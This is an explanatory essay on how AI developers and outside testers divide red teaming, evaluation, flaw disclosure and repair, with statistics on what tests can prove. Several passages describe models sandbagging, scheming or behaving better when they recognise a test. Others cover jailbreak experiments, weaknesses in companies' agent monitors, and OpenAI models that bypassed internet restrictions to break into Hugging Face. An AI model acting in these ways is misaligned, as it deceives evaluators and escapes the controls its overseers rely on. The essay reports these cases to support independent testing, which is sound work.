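# How building AI systems and testing them for flaws are divided between developers and outside researchers

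## Who builds, who tests and who can repair

An AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is an organisation that trains an AI model and decides on its release. The developer tests the model before anyone else has access to it. It is usually also the only party that can change the model later, because it keeps the weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds) on its own computers. Outside researchers, who test the system but do not work for the developer, tend to start later and have less access. They look for flaws that the developer missed, or knew about but did not report.

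Developers and outside researchers cannot easily do without each other. A company draws on inside knowledge when it describes its own model, but it has a stake in what it reports. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent checks on the leading companies, that outsiders may have no such stake but still lack the access they need to judge the risk.

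### Flaws, evaluations, red teams and audits

A flaw is a property of an AI system that could cause harm or that breaks a stated rule. Security engineers use a narrower term, vulnerability, for a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and many AI flaws do not fit that definition. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a model that an independent auditor has passed as unbiased and that later turns out to be biased against a group nobody examined. No attacker is involved, but members of the group would want to know about the bias. The same paper notes that one spam message slipping past a filter gives the filter's maker almost no useful information, whereas a method for getting any message past it is worth reporting. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reserves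 the word incident for real events that have already led to harm, loss or a broken policy, so a product can have a flaw for months without an incident.

An evaluation is a planned test of what a system can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do. In June 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR published an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model it had tested before release. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks through an API, a connection that lets a program send inputs and receive outputs. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve, and it did so well overall that METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR instead relied on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic to judge that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

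Red teaming means searching for flaws by acting as an adversary or a careless user would. An evaluator wants a measurement that answers a question, whereas a red teamer suspects that something will break and may find nothing or a single alarming transcript. The activities overlap, since anyone can count successful attacks and use the count as an evaluation.

An audit checks a system or a company against stated criteria and ends in a written conclusion. Such criteria are hard to find for AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies rarely make standardised safety claims that a checker could confirm or refute. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers the science too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR never meant to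 claim that it had audited anything.

Some recent work still comes close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compares Anthropic's account of its models with the company's own early-warning threshold. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Whatever METR calls it, the review includes a criterion, a check and a written conclusion.

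### The people who test

Eight groups do most of the looking:

- In-house testers are employees of the developer. Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026, the one METR reviewed, is the kind of document their work feeds.
- Contractors and recruited experts come in for a particular job. OpenAI has subject-matter experts try its models on real tasks from their own fields and give structured feedback.
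- Non-profit evaluators include METR, to which Anthropic began giving employee-like access in October 2026.
- Commercial evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture, which also appears in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).
- Government institutes test models before release. UK AISI and its American counterpart have found safety issues that developers then fixed before launch, as Brundage and colleagues report.
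- Academics study the models and also the machinery around them. At the University of Edinburgh, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports of flaws, in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*.
- Bounty hunters search for a reward under a standing offer. OpenAI takes their reports through Bugcrowd, a platform that runs such schemes.
- Users and journalists stumble on flaws or chase them. Many of their finds end up in the AI Incident Database, a public collection from which Piao and colleagues drew 1,130 incidents up to the end of 2024.

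For most purposes, which group a tester belongs to matters less than whether the tester has an agreement with the developer. Invited evaluators have such an agreement, while uninvited researchers usually work through the public product without one. METR is normally invited, a curious customer never is, and an academic may or may not be. The newest arrangement is the embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access to some of its systems and staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four outside assessors as a partial step towards this arrangement.

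### Seven steps from test to remedy

Finding a flaw protects people only once someone acts on it. Going from a test to a remedy takes seven steps, and the developer controls most of them.

1. Access. The tester needs some way to use the system. Developers decide who gets it and in what form, as Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described the whole business as resting on companies' voluntary cooperation. Most outsiders get black-box access: they can send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more. Until recently they often tested only the final checkpoint (a saved version of the model) shortly before launch, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Models with openly published weights are the exception, since anyone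 can download and examine those.

2. Search. The tester looks for flaws. Outsiders are strong here, because they bring languages, trades and tricks that the developer's staff may lack, and an uninvited researcher chooses what to try. Ideas are not quite enough, though. In a 2025 joint exercise of government institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote tests on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the main testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models itself.

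3. Report. The finder tells someone who can act. Whether to do so is the finder's choice, while the developer sets the address and the form. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found anything from 7 fields, on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form, to 53, on the form of MITRE ATLAS, a project that catalogues attacks on AI systems. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports.

4. Triage. The recipient decides whether the problem is real, whether it falls within the scheme's scope and how urgent it is. For its own products, that recipient is normally the developer. Google, for instance, defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme. Poor information slows the sorting: engineers need to know the model, the version, the user's location and whether the user came through the website or the API, and most forms have a set field only for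 the model's name.

5. Repair. The developer changes the system. A business that builds on someone else's closed model can patch its own software around it, but it cannot mend the model. Nor is mending always simple. Ordinary software bugs tend to have a clear fix, whereas a flaw in a model may call for retraining, a different architecture or a narrower stated purpose, as Cattell and colleagues explain. Outsiders often cannot tell whether anything happened. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) covers 179 outside findings of significant risk, and for 154 of them its researchers found no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. Companies may have fixed some of those quietly, so the figure measures silence better than it measures neglect.

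6. Retest. Someone checks that the repair worked and broke nothing else. The developer can do this at will. An outsider using the public product usually cannot see which version is running, and companies frequently update their systems without giving evaluators access for a fresh assessment.

7. Publication. An uninvited researcher can decide to go public, at some legal risk. An invited evaluator has to follow the agreement. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative; METR had the right to say so.

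Outside researchers have the most say in searching for flaws and publishing what they find. Publication comes last, but it is the only step that can put pressure on a developer who has ignored a report.

### One flaw, two routes

In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to launch a customer-service chatbot. When a customer asks about "my last order", the chatbot occasionally replies with another customer's name and address.

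Suppose first that an invited evaluator finds the flaw. She has a contract, a test account and two weeks with an unreleased version. Her tests include privacy between accounts, so she creates a few hundred imaginary customers, runs thousands of conversations and finds six leaks. She sends the transcripts, the failure rate and the exact version tested to an engineer whose name she already has. Triage takes a day. The engineer's main task is to find the cause. If the software around the model is fetching the wrong record, a stricter permission check will probably fix it. If the model has memorised personal details from its training data, the developer may have to retrain it and delay the launch.

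The evaluator's contract determines whether she can test the repaired version and what she may publish. The developer's launch document may include a line about a privacy problem that outside testers found and engineers fixed, or it may not mention the problem. No real customer has lost any data, but the public may never learn how close that came to happening.

Suppose the developer never tested the chatbot for leaks of personal data, and after launch a student asking about a parcel sees a stranger's address. He needed no permission to discover this. To check whether the leak can be repeated, he opens a second account and tries to make the chatbot reveal his own details from the first, so that he doesn't collect anyone else's. Even this may breach the terms of use, and he risks being sued or banned unless the company offers a safe harbour (a promise not to do either to good-faith testers).

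Then he has to find out whom to tell. Piao and colleagues found no disclosure channel at 36% of the vendors they studied. If this company has one, the student's report stands a good chance, because data leaks are among the flaws that vendors most consistently accept. His chances would have been much worse with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its own rules, because only 27% of vendors put jailbreaks in scope. Only 17% included hallucinations, meaning confident false statements.

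His report goes into a queue. The engineers may struggle to reproduce the leak because he doesn't know the chatbot's version and has only two screenshots, whereas the evaluator had a failure rate. Meanwhile, the chatbot keeps answering customers. Some weeks later he asks the same question and gets a correct answer, but the fault only appeared occasionally, so one correct answer is weak evidence that it has been fixed.

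He does have his own account of the matter. Under coordinated disclosure, he would report the flaw privately, give the company an agreed time to repair it and then publish. If the company never answers, he can publish anyway or call a journalist. The evaluator knew far more about the flaw, but she would have had to check her contract before going public.

### History

Most of this comes from software security. Over some thirty years, software companies and independent researchers settled on the routine the student followed, in which the researcher tells the vendor privately, allows time for a repair, and then tells the public. From 1999 a shared catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, listed publicly known security holes in standard entries, so that people could tell whether they were discussing the same one. Some companies also paid researchers bug bounties for reporting flaws,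 and the United States government later required its civilian agencies to adopt disclosure policies. This system suited AI poorly. Cattell and colleagues could point to only two entries in the catalogue for machine-learning systems, and the catalogue's definition of a vulnerability excluded most complaints about bias.

The idea of applying these habits to AI was not new by then. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), written after a 2019 workshop, urged developers to run red-team exercises and share their methods and tools, to try bounties for bias and safety flaws, and to help work out who would conduct and pay for outside audits. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic released 38,961 red-team attacks on its own models, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). A collection of about 5,000 conversations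 already existed, but Anthropic's was, to its makers' knowledge, the first to include attacks on a model trained for safety with human feedback. Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers, mostly at $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, and about 50 of them produced some 80% of the attacks. These outside workers searched for flaws, while Anthropic set the task, trained the models and published the results. That same summer, Beth Barnes left OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations, as TIME later reported. She went on to found the organisation now called METR.

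Outside testing has since grown from a few hundred people paid by the task into a profession with government institutes, contracts and testers working inside the companies, but developers still control most of the steps needed to repair a flaw. This raises the questions of who does which part of the work, why developers let outsiders in and outsiders take the job, and whether the public is any safer as a result.

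## What in-house and outside testers each find

An in-house tester starts with knowledge that outsiders rarely have. She may know what went into the training data, which bad behaviours her colleagues tried to train away, and which of those came back. She can run one test on a series of checkpoints to see roughly when a flaw appeared. If she finds something, she can message the engineer who can repair it and check the repair the same day. She could have used the system's internal records to trace why the chatbot gave out a stranger's address.

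An outside pharmacist will notice a dangerous dose that a software engineer would miss. The language used in testing also matters. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of attack prompts. One described asking a model whether long use of a mobile phone would harm the eyes. In English, the model sarcastically suggested that going blind now would save trouble later, while in Chinese it dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. Another interviewee had found that a model could be safe in any single language but still respond unsafely when a sentence switched languages between phrases.

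Most outsiders also have no stake in the launch date, which turns out to matter a good deal.

### Pressure and familiarity

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or do closely related work. Nine worked in-house, and the others were five university researchers, two contractors and an outside risk expert. One of the university researchers thought that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model search more narrowly, because they look for faults that follow from the training, and so walk into the developers' "defense trap".

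Timing seems to have caused more trouble than familiarity. Eleven interviewees described testing that began only after the software was built, and four described testing just before release, when any serious finding would delay the release. An engineer who tested a virtual try-on app for clothes and make-up described a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. At a social media company, four people divided a list of keywords among themselves and discussed nothing beyond it. An employee of an online shop said her company aimed to be the second-least compliant in AI safety because it expected regulators to go after the least compliant.

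The two contractors gave the bluntest accounts, though. On the fifth day of one exercise, one contractor's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. The other contractor's team broke into a weather-forecasting system and paused its sensors. The defenders couldn't fix the weakness, and furious managers ordered the attacks to stop. Outside testers are evidently still subject to the pressure to launch on time if the client decides how the exercise ends.

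Seventeen interviews cannot show how common any of this is. More than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience, and many worked on shopping, education or social media products rather than on the most advanced models. But the pressures they describe would exist wherever a company tests late and a delay costs money.

### What a second tester adds

Two testers will normally find more flaws than one tester would, and how many more depends on whether they miss the same ones. Safety engineers worked out how to calculate this decades ago. Designers of aircraft and railway systems sometimes had separate teams write the same program, hoping that the versions would not fail together. Littlewood and Miller (1989) modelled the effect of having such teams work in deliberately different ways. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software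 fault detection techniques*, then applied the model to people searching a single program for faults.

For any given flaw, let *a* be the chance that tester A misses it and *b* the chance that tester B misses it. Some flaws are harder to find than others, so both numbers vary from flaw to flaw. Assume that on each particular flaw the testers succeed or fail independently, meaning that they don't compare notes. For a flaw picked at random, then:

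**chance that both miss it = (average of *a*) × (average of *b*) + covariance of *a* and *b***

The covariance of *a* and *b* is positive if the flaws that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B.

Suppose a tester has a 10% chance of missing each flaw in the half she finds easy and a 90% chance of missing each flaw in the half she finds hard, so her average miss rate is 50%. If a colleague has the same blind spots, they both miss an easy flaw 1% of the time and a hard one 81% of the time, for an average of 41%. Multiplying their average miss rates gives only 25%, and the difference of 16 percentage points is the covariance. If the colleague instead has the opposite strengths, the chance that both miss any given flaw is 10% × 90%, or 9%.

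The formula also shows why a company gains less than it might hope from running its own tests twice. The two sets of miss rates are then identical, so the covariance becomes a variance, which is never negative.

A tester who misses more flaws can even be the better hire if their weaknesses differ from the in-house tester's. The in-house tester from the example could be paired with either of two hypothetical candidates. The first misses only 40% of flaws but shares her weaknesses, missing 5% of the half she finds easy and 75% of the half she finds hard. Together they miss 34%. The second misses 60% of flaws, including 90% of her easy half but only 30% of her hard half, and together with her misses 18%.

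Littlewood and colleagues used individual miss rates from an experiment to calculate how many faults pairs of testers would miss. Psychologists had trained computer science students either to read the code of railway-signalling programs or to test the programs by running them. Each of two programs contained eight planted faults. In one program, the readers missed 44% of the faults on average and the students who ran the program missed 49%, so a mixed pair would miss 21.7% if their misses were independent. But the two methods had different weaknesses. For example, 15% of the readers missed one fault that 94% of the runners missed. The calculated figure for a mixed pair was therefore lower, at 17.9%, compared with 25.3% for two readers. In the other program, the covariance between the two methods' miss rates was slightly positive and the gain was smaller, although a mixed pair would still miss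 fewer faults than two readers or two runners. The experiment didn't test actual pairs, but the calculations suggest that useful differences between testers exist outside textbook examples.

### How different outsiders really are

Some evidence suggests that outside AI testers may miss many of the same flaws as in-house testers. All 22 people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. Nineteen studied attacks that consist of a single message, although a model that refuses a blunt request may comply over a longer conversation. None had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. This is partly because the interviewers recruited through websites where computer scientists publish data and code. Even so, shared training and professional networks would tend to make outside and in-house testers miss the same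 flaws.

Shared test material also limits what outside testers add. Ten of the 22 reused existing collections of prompts, and usually adopted someone else's definition of harm along with them. One interviewee, who had used a popular collection called BeaverTails, complained that many of its harmful requests were the same request in different words. Developers can download these collections too, and an outsider who runs a public test set that the developer has already run is likely to find little new.

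Instructions can have a similar effect. For its 2022 exercise, Anthropic told crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" and left the rest to them. Other organisers name a risk and supply definitions, examples and rules. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then reports an experiment on how much the wording matters.

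The study began with instructions from five real exercises run by Anthropic, Meta, UK AISI, the Korean university KAIST and the security company Gray Swan. A language model rewrote each for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) and at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions. For example, the broadest level might cover "physical harm", while the narrowest covered making ricin, a poison. An AI agent wrote 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five models with openly published weights, for 22,500 attempts in all. Another AI model graded the 20,812 usable responses.

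Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded less often when the instructions explicitly defined harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). Medium-length instructions did worse than short or long ones. The effect of detail depended on the subject. Against GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded model, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and instructions specifically about ricin 5.3%, apparently because naming the poison triggered refusals. For psychological harm, the narrowest instructions did best across the five models.

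Overall, changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the model under test shifted them by a factor of about 1.31. A low number of successful attacks may therefore reflect the instructions nearly as much as the model, and Feffer and colleagues want red teamers to publish their instructions with their results.

The attackers in this experiment were AI agents, and people may respond to instructions differently. The results on examples and definitions are also weaker than they look, because those features came with the five original texts, and other differences between the texts could explain the results. The experimenters did control the kind of harm and the level of detail. They found the same patterns when a stronger model wrote the attacks.

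An invited evaluator should be careful about whose brief she accepts, because she takes on some of the developer's blind spots if the developer writes it. An uninvited researcher writes his own brief, which may be poor, but its gaps are less likely to match the developer's.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Comparing two lists of flaws can give a rough idea of how many remain undiscovered. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks and releases them, then catches a second batch and checks what share is marked. Software engineers borrowed the method for inspections, with two teams of reviewers in place of the two catches.

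Suppose one team finds 60 flaws, another finds 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found 20 of the first team's 60, or a third. If it also found a third of all flaws, its 40 are a third of the total, so the total is about 120. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 60 × 40 ÷ 20 = 120. The teams have found 80 different flaws, so about 40 remain unfound.

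This estimate works only if the second team is no more likely to find a flaw the first team found than one it missed. Similar teams find the same easy flaws, which increases the overlap. Because the method divides by the overlap, the estimate comes out too low. The error can be very large. Suppose there are 200 flaws and each tester from the earlier example finds 100 on average.

| Blind spots | On both lists | Estimated total | Estimated to remain | Really remaining |
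|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The same | 82 | 122 | 4 | 82 |
| Unrelated | 50 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Opposite | 18 | 556 | 374 | 18 |

If in-house and outside testers had the same blind spots, their lists of flaws would overlap heavily, and they would conclude that they had almost finished with 82 flaws still to find. Testers with opposite blind spots would have little overlap and would worry that they had missed many flaws, even though they had found nearly all of them. Heavy overlap is therefore weak reassurance unless the two teams worked in very different ways.

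AI adds its own difficulty, because someone has to decide what counts as one flaw. Two differently worded prompts that get past the same safeguard could count as one flaw or two, and the choice changes both the totals and the overlap between the in-house and outside lists. The calculation also requires both lists, and outsiders seldom see the developer's. Even a perfect count would be a poor measure of danger, since it gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a catastrophic one.

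### What finding nothing proves

Suppose a tester sends a model *n* prompts, drawn at random from those that users will send, and sees no harmful answers. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. She can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 1% after 300 clean prompts and 0.1% after 3,000.

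In July 2026 a researcher at APIsec Research Labs applied this reasoning to eight widely used test sets. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that such tests are good evidence about common harms and very poor evidence about rare ones. AdvBench, a popular collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model passes all of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. For a chatbot that holds a million conversations a day, that could still mean up to 5,700 failures daily. A model that fails once in a thousand prompts would pass all of AdvBench 59% of the time.

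| True failure rate | Prompts needed for a clean result to be less than 5% likely |
|---|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the practical maximum, and the last row requires more than that. Help with biological or chemical weapons might be that rare, but nobody knows. Real test sets also provide less information than their size suggests, because many prompts are variants of one another. If AdvBench consisted of families of 25 moderately similar prompts, its 520 prompts would provide about as much information as 150 unrelated ones.

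To be 99% confident that a protection system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000, testers need about 46,000 demands without a failure. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, mention that engineers ran a test of this kind for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. They also describe the cautious approach to repairs, in which testers treat the repaired program as new and restart the count from zero. Under that rule, an AI developer who changes a model every few weeks would rarely get far into the count before having to restart it.

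All of this assumes random prompts, but an adversary reads each refusal and adjusts the next attempt. If one prompt in a million works, he has to find it only once, and then he can share it. The 3/*n* bound covers only the kind of prompt in the test. Kaur compared two popular test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The test prompts may still resemble real attacks, but no large public collection of attacks exists to check them against.

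A skilled red teamer can provide stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose her campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. A fixed test set meant to distinguish a model that fails once in a thousand prompts from one that fails half as often would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much. But if the campaign also breaks 85% of acceptable models, its failure lowers the odds by only a third, so a high success rate alone doesn't make a campaign informative. The campaign also counts as a single trial, however many messages she sends, because each message depends on the reply to the last.

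These percentages are illustrative. To measure the real ones, a tester needs models already known to have or lack the flaw. According to Kaur, developers routinely build models with a known dangerous ability for comparison, but almost never report how often their tests detect it. In-house testers are much better placed to measure this than most outsiders.

Outsiders have an advantage in proving that a flaw exists, because one reproducible failure is enough and even a student with a single account can produce it. No number of clean runs can prove that a flaw is absent. Even gathering substantial evidence of its absence takes a large budget and a model version that doesn't change during testing, and the developer is most likely to have both.

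### Two developers test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already public, and the companies relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

OpenAI (2025) reported that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. In hallucination tests, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which avoided false statements but made the models less useful. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that, among the OpenAI models Anthropic tested, o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini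 were more willing to cooperate with misuse. Neither company found a model that seemed seriously misaligned.

The scores don't fairly rank the models. For one test, OpenAI replayed conversations that its red teamers had developed against OpenAI's own models. Claude did well, but it may have weaknesses that those conversations didn't test. In one jailbreak test, Claude performed as well as o3 once OpenAI accounted for the automatic grader's mistakes. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* quotes Anthropic as calling the science of such evaluations "new and far from mature".

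OpenAI thought that Anthropic's results broadly matched its existing research priorities, including misuse and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily). The less familiar tests covered whistleblowing, spirituality and what Anthropic called bizarre behaviour. It is unclear what this agreement means. Both companies may have already found the main problems, or they may overlook the same things because they build similar products by similar methods, which would make the agreement misleading. Rivals who test each other's models have no stake in the launch date, which had already passed in this case, but they still bring their own assumptions.

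### An outside check on a developer's claims

Outsiders can also check what a developer concludes from its own tests. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It considered the model so capable at hacking that it limited access to selected organisations and began a programme to secure important software. Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, and in June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence.

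Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separated finding weaknesses in software from building exploits (working attacks that use a known weakness), two abilities that Anthropic had announced together. For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, so Anthropic's claim held up. Some sceptics had looked at results for an early checkpoint, which was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners.

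The claim about finding weaknesses had less support. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses with similar funding. On curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had reportedly already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. This is only weak evidence against the model, because good and excellent models would get similar results on software with few flaws left. Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding weaknesses was unclear, and that the model's advantage was probably in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

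The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model directly. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, which fits the favourable half of Epoch AI's verdict. Epoch AI worked from published results, many of them from developers' documents. Those results were enough to correct an inference, but Epoch AI would have had little chance of noticing if a developer had measured something badly.

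## What outside evaluators are allowed to see and publish

Epoch AI could have noticed a bad measurement only by seeing how a developer's staff ran their tests. Developers give outsiders different levels of access, from using the public product to working in the company's office. Each higher level lets outsiders answer more questions, but it usually brings new limits on what they may tell the public.

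### From the public product to a desk in the office

Anyone can test the public product without the company's help, and that is enough to learn how it behaves with users, for example by counting the addresses it leaks or the jailbreaks that succeed. Open weights let outsiders do more testing without the developer's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models, 12 of which METR wrote in partnership with the developers. The other three, written without any company involvement, cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models with open weights.

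An outside tester of a closed product can't see most of what produced an answer. She can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or a separate filter, or whether the company already knew about the flaw she found. *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), a recommendation from NTIA, the American telecommunications agency, acknowledges that outsiders can run some evaluations on their own but will sometimes need access to the system.

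Early access to the release version lets testers warn of flaws before launch. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. Having both helps because testers may have little time to examine a launch candidate, but without one they can't know whether a flaw found in an early checkpoint survived into the product. With either version, testers see roughly what a customer would see, but before launch.

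Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who got past its defences. Developers call such a version "helpful-only", because it answers any request, however harmful. Suppose a release version refuses 98 of 100 requests for help with a dangerous pathogen. A new jailbreak would be serious if the helpful-only version answered all 100 competently, because the safeguards would be the only protection, but it would hardly matter if the answers were nonsense.

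OpenAI has given outsiders this kind of access for some years. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), organisations working on cybersecurity and biological risk tested models with and without safeguards. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a panel of experts also tried their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and scored how much it would help a novice. These testers couldn't use the answers alone to rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms because it detects a test.

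A tester looking for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) needs to see more than the model's answers. Several organisations received direct access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which might be the only place where signs of sandbagging or scheming (covertly working against the developer) appear. With a series of checkpoints, or versions of the model saved during training, an outside tester can find when a flaw first appeared, as an in-house tester would. Full white-box access adds the model's weights and internal activity. Even with all of this, the tester can't see how the company uses the model or what its staff do when something goes wrong.

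Outside evaluators sometimes get access to internal records and staff interviews. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read drafts with and without redactions, then obtained more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. When METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 report, it saw five passages missing from the public version, an internal review of the report, and the questions from a staff survey on how employees used the models.

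Such records can change how a public statement reads. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought the estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but few readers would have guessed how close to 2 Anthropic thought the factor was.

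The main argument for putting evaluators inside a company is that reviewers who work from records depend on the company to choose those records, and won't know which ones are missing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as access comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments, covering live systems, documents and people. An embedded evaluator who finds a surprising result can ask the person who ran the test about it the same day. Evaluators from METR have also stress-tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and found weaknesses the companies didn't know about.

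Even evaluators who work on site can have limited access. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing bypassed restrictions on their internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators had so much material to review that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

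### Why black-box access is not enough for an audit

An auditor with black-box access can use the 3/*n* bound to generalise from her prompts to the system's overall behaviour, provided that the model treats a test like any other conversation. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator that specialises in scheming, warned in May that auditors can no longer safely assume this. Some models show evaluation awareness, meaning that they can tell a test from real use, and they may behave better during the test.

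Suppose a model gives harmful answers in 1% of real conversations, but recognises 90% of test prompts as tests and gives no harmful answers to those. A tester who sends 3,000 prompts will see about three harmful answers, while 3,000 real conversations would have produced about 30. Sending more prompts of the same kind will only give her a more precise estimate of the 0.1% test rate, not the 1% real rate, because the model will recognise 90% of those too.

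An outside evaluator with white-box access has some ways to deal with a model that recognises when it is being tested. She can look for internal activity that accompanies this recognition, suppress it, and run the test again. She can also retrain a copy of the model to draw out an ability it might be hiding. To find jailbreaks, she can use the weights to calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a harmful answer, while a black-box tester has to guess. She also has a better chance of finding the cause of a flaw, which may remain if a repair blocks only the prompts in her report.

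These methods are far from perfect, but they matter for showing that a system is safe enough. That is harder than proving that a flaw exists, which evaluators can do without them, and black-box evidence of safety becomes weaker as models get better at recognizing tests.

### The developers' replies

Developers don't generally deny any of this, but they answer that deeper access has drawbacks, most obviously the risk to secrecy. Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. The company wants evaluators to see this material and give the public reasoned conclusions in its place. That is a reasonable answer to the problem of publication, but it doesn't justify keeping evaluators out.

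Security is a harder objection, because every organisation that can log in to an unreleased model gives thieves another target. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within METR, partly to limit who could leak what. Even so, METR's *Updates* disclose two incidents from 2026, the theft of a key to public models and a later probe of METR's publicly reachable systems. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive in either case, but a developer might not want to rely on that for its most capable model.

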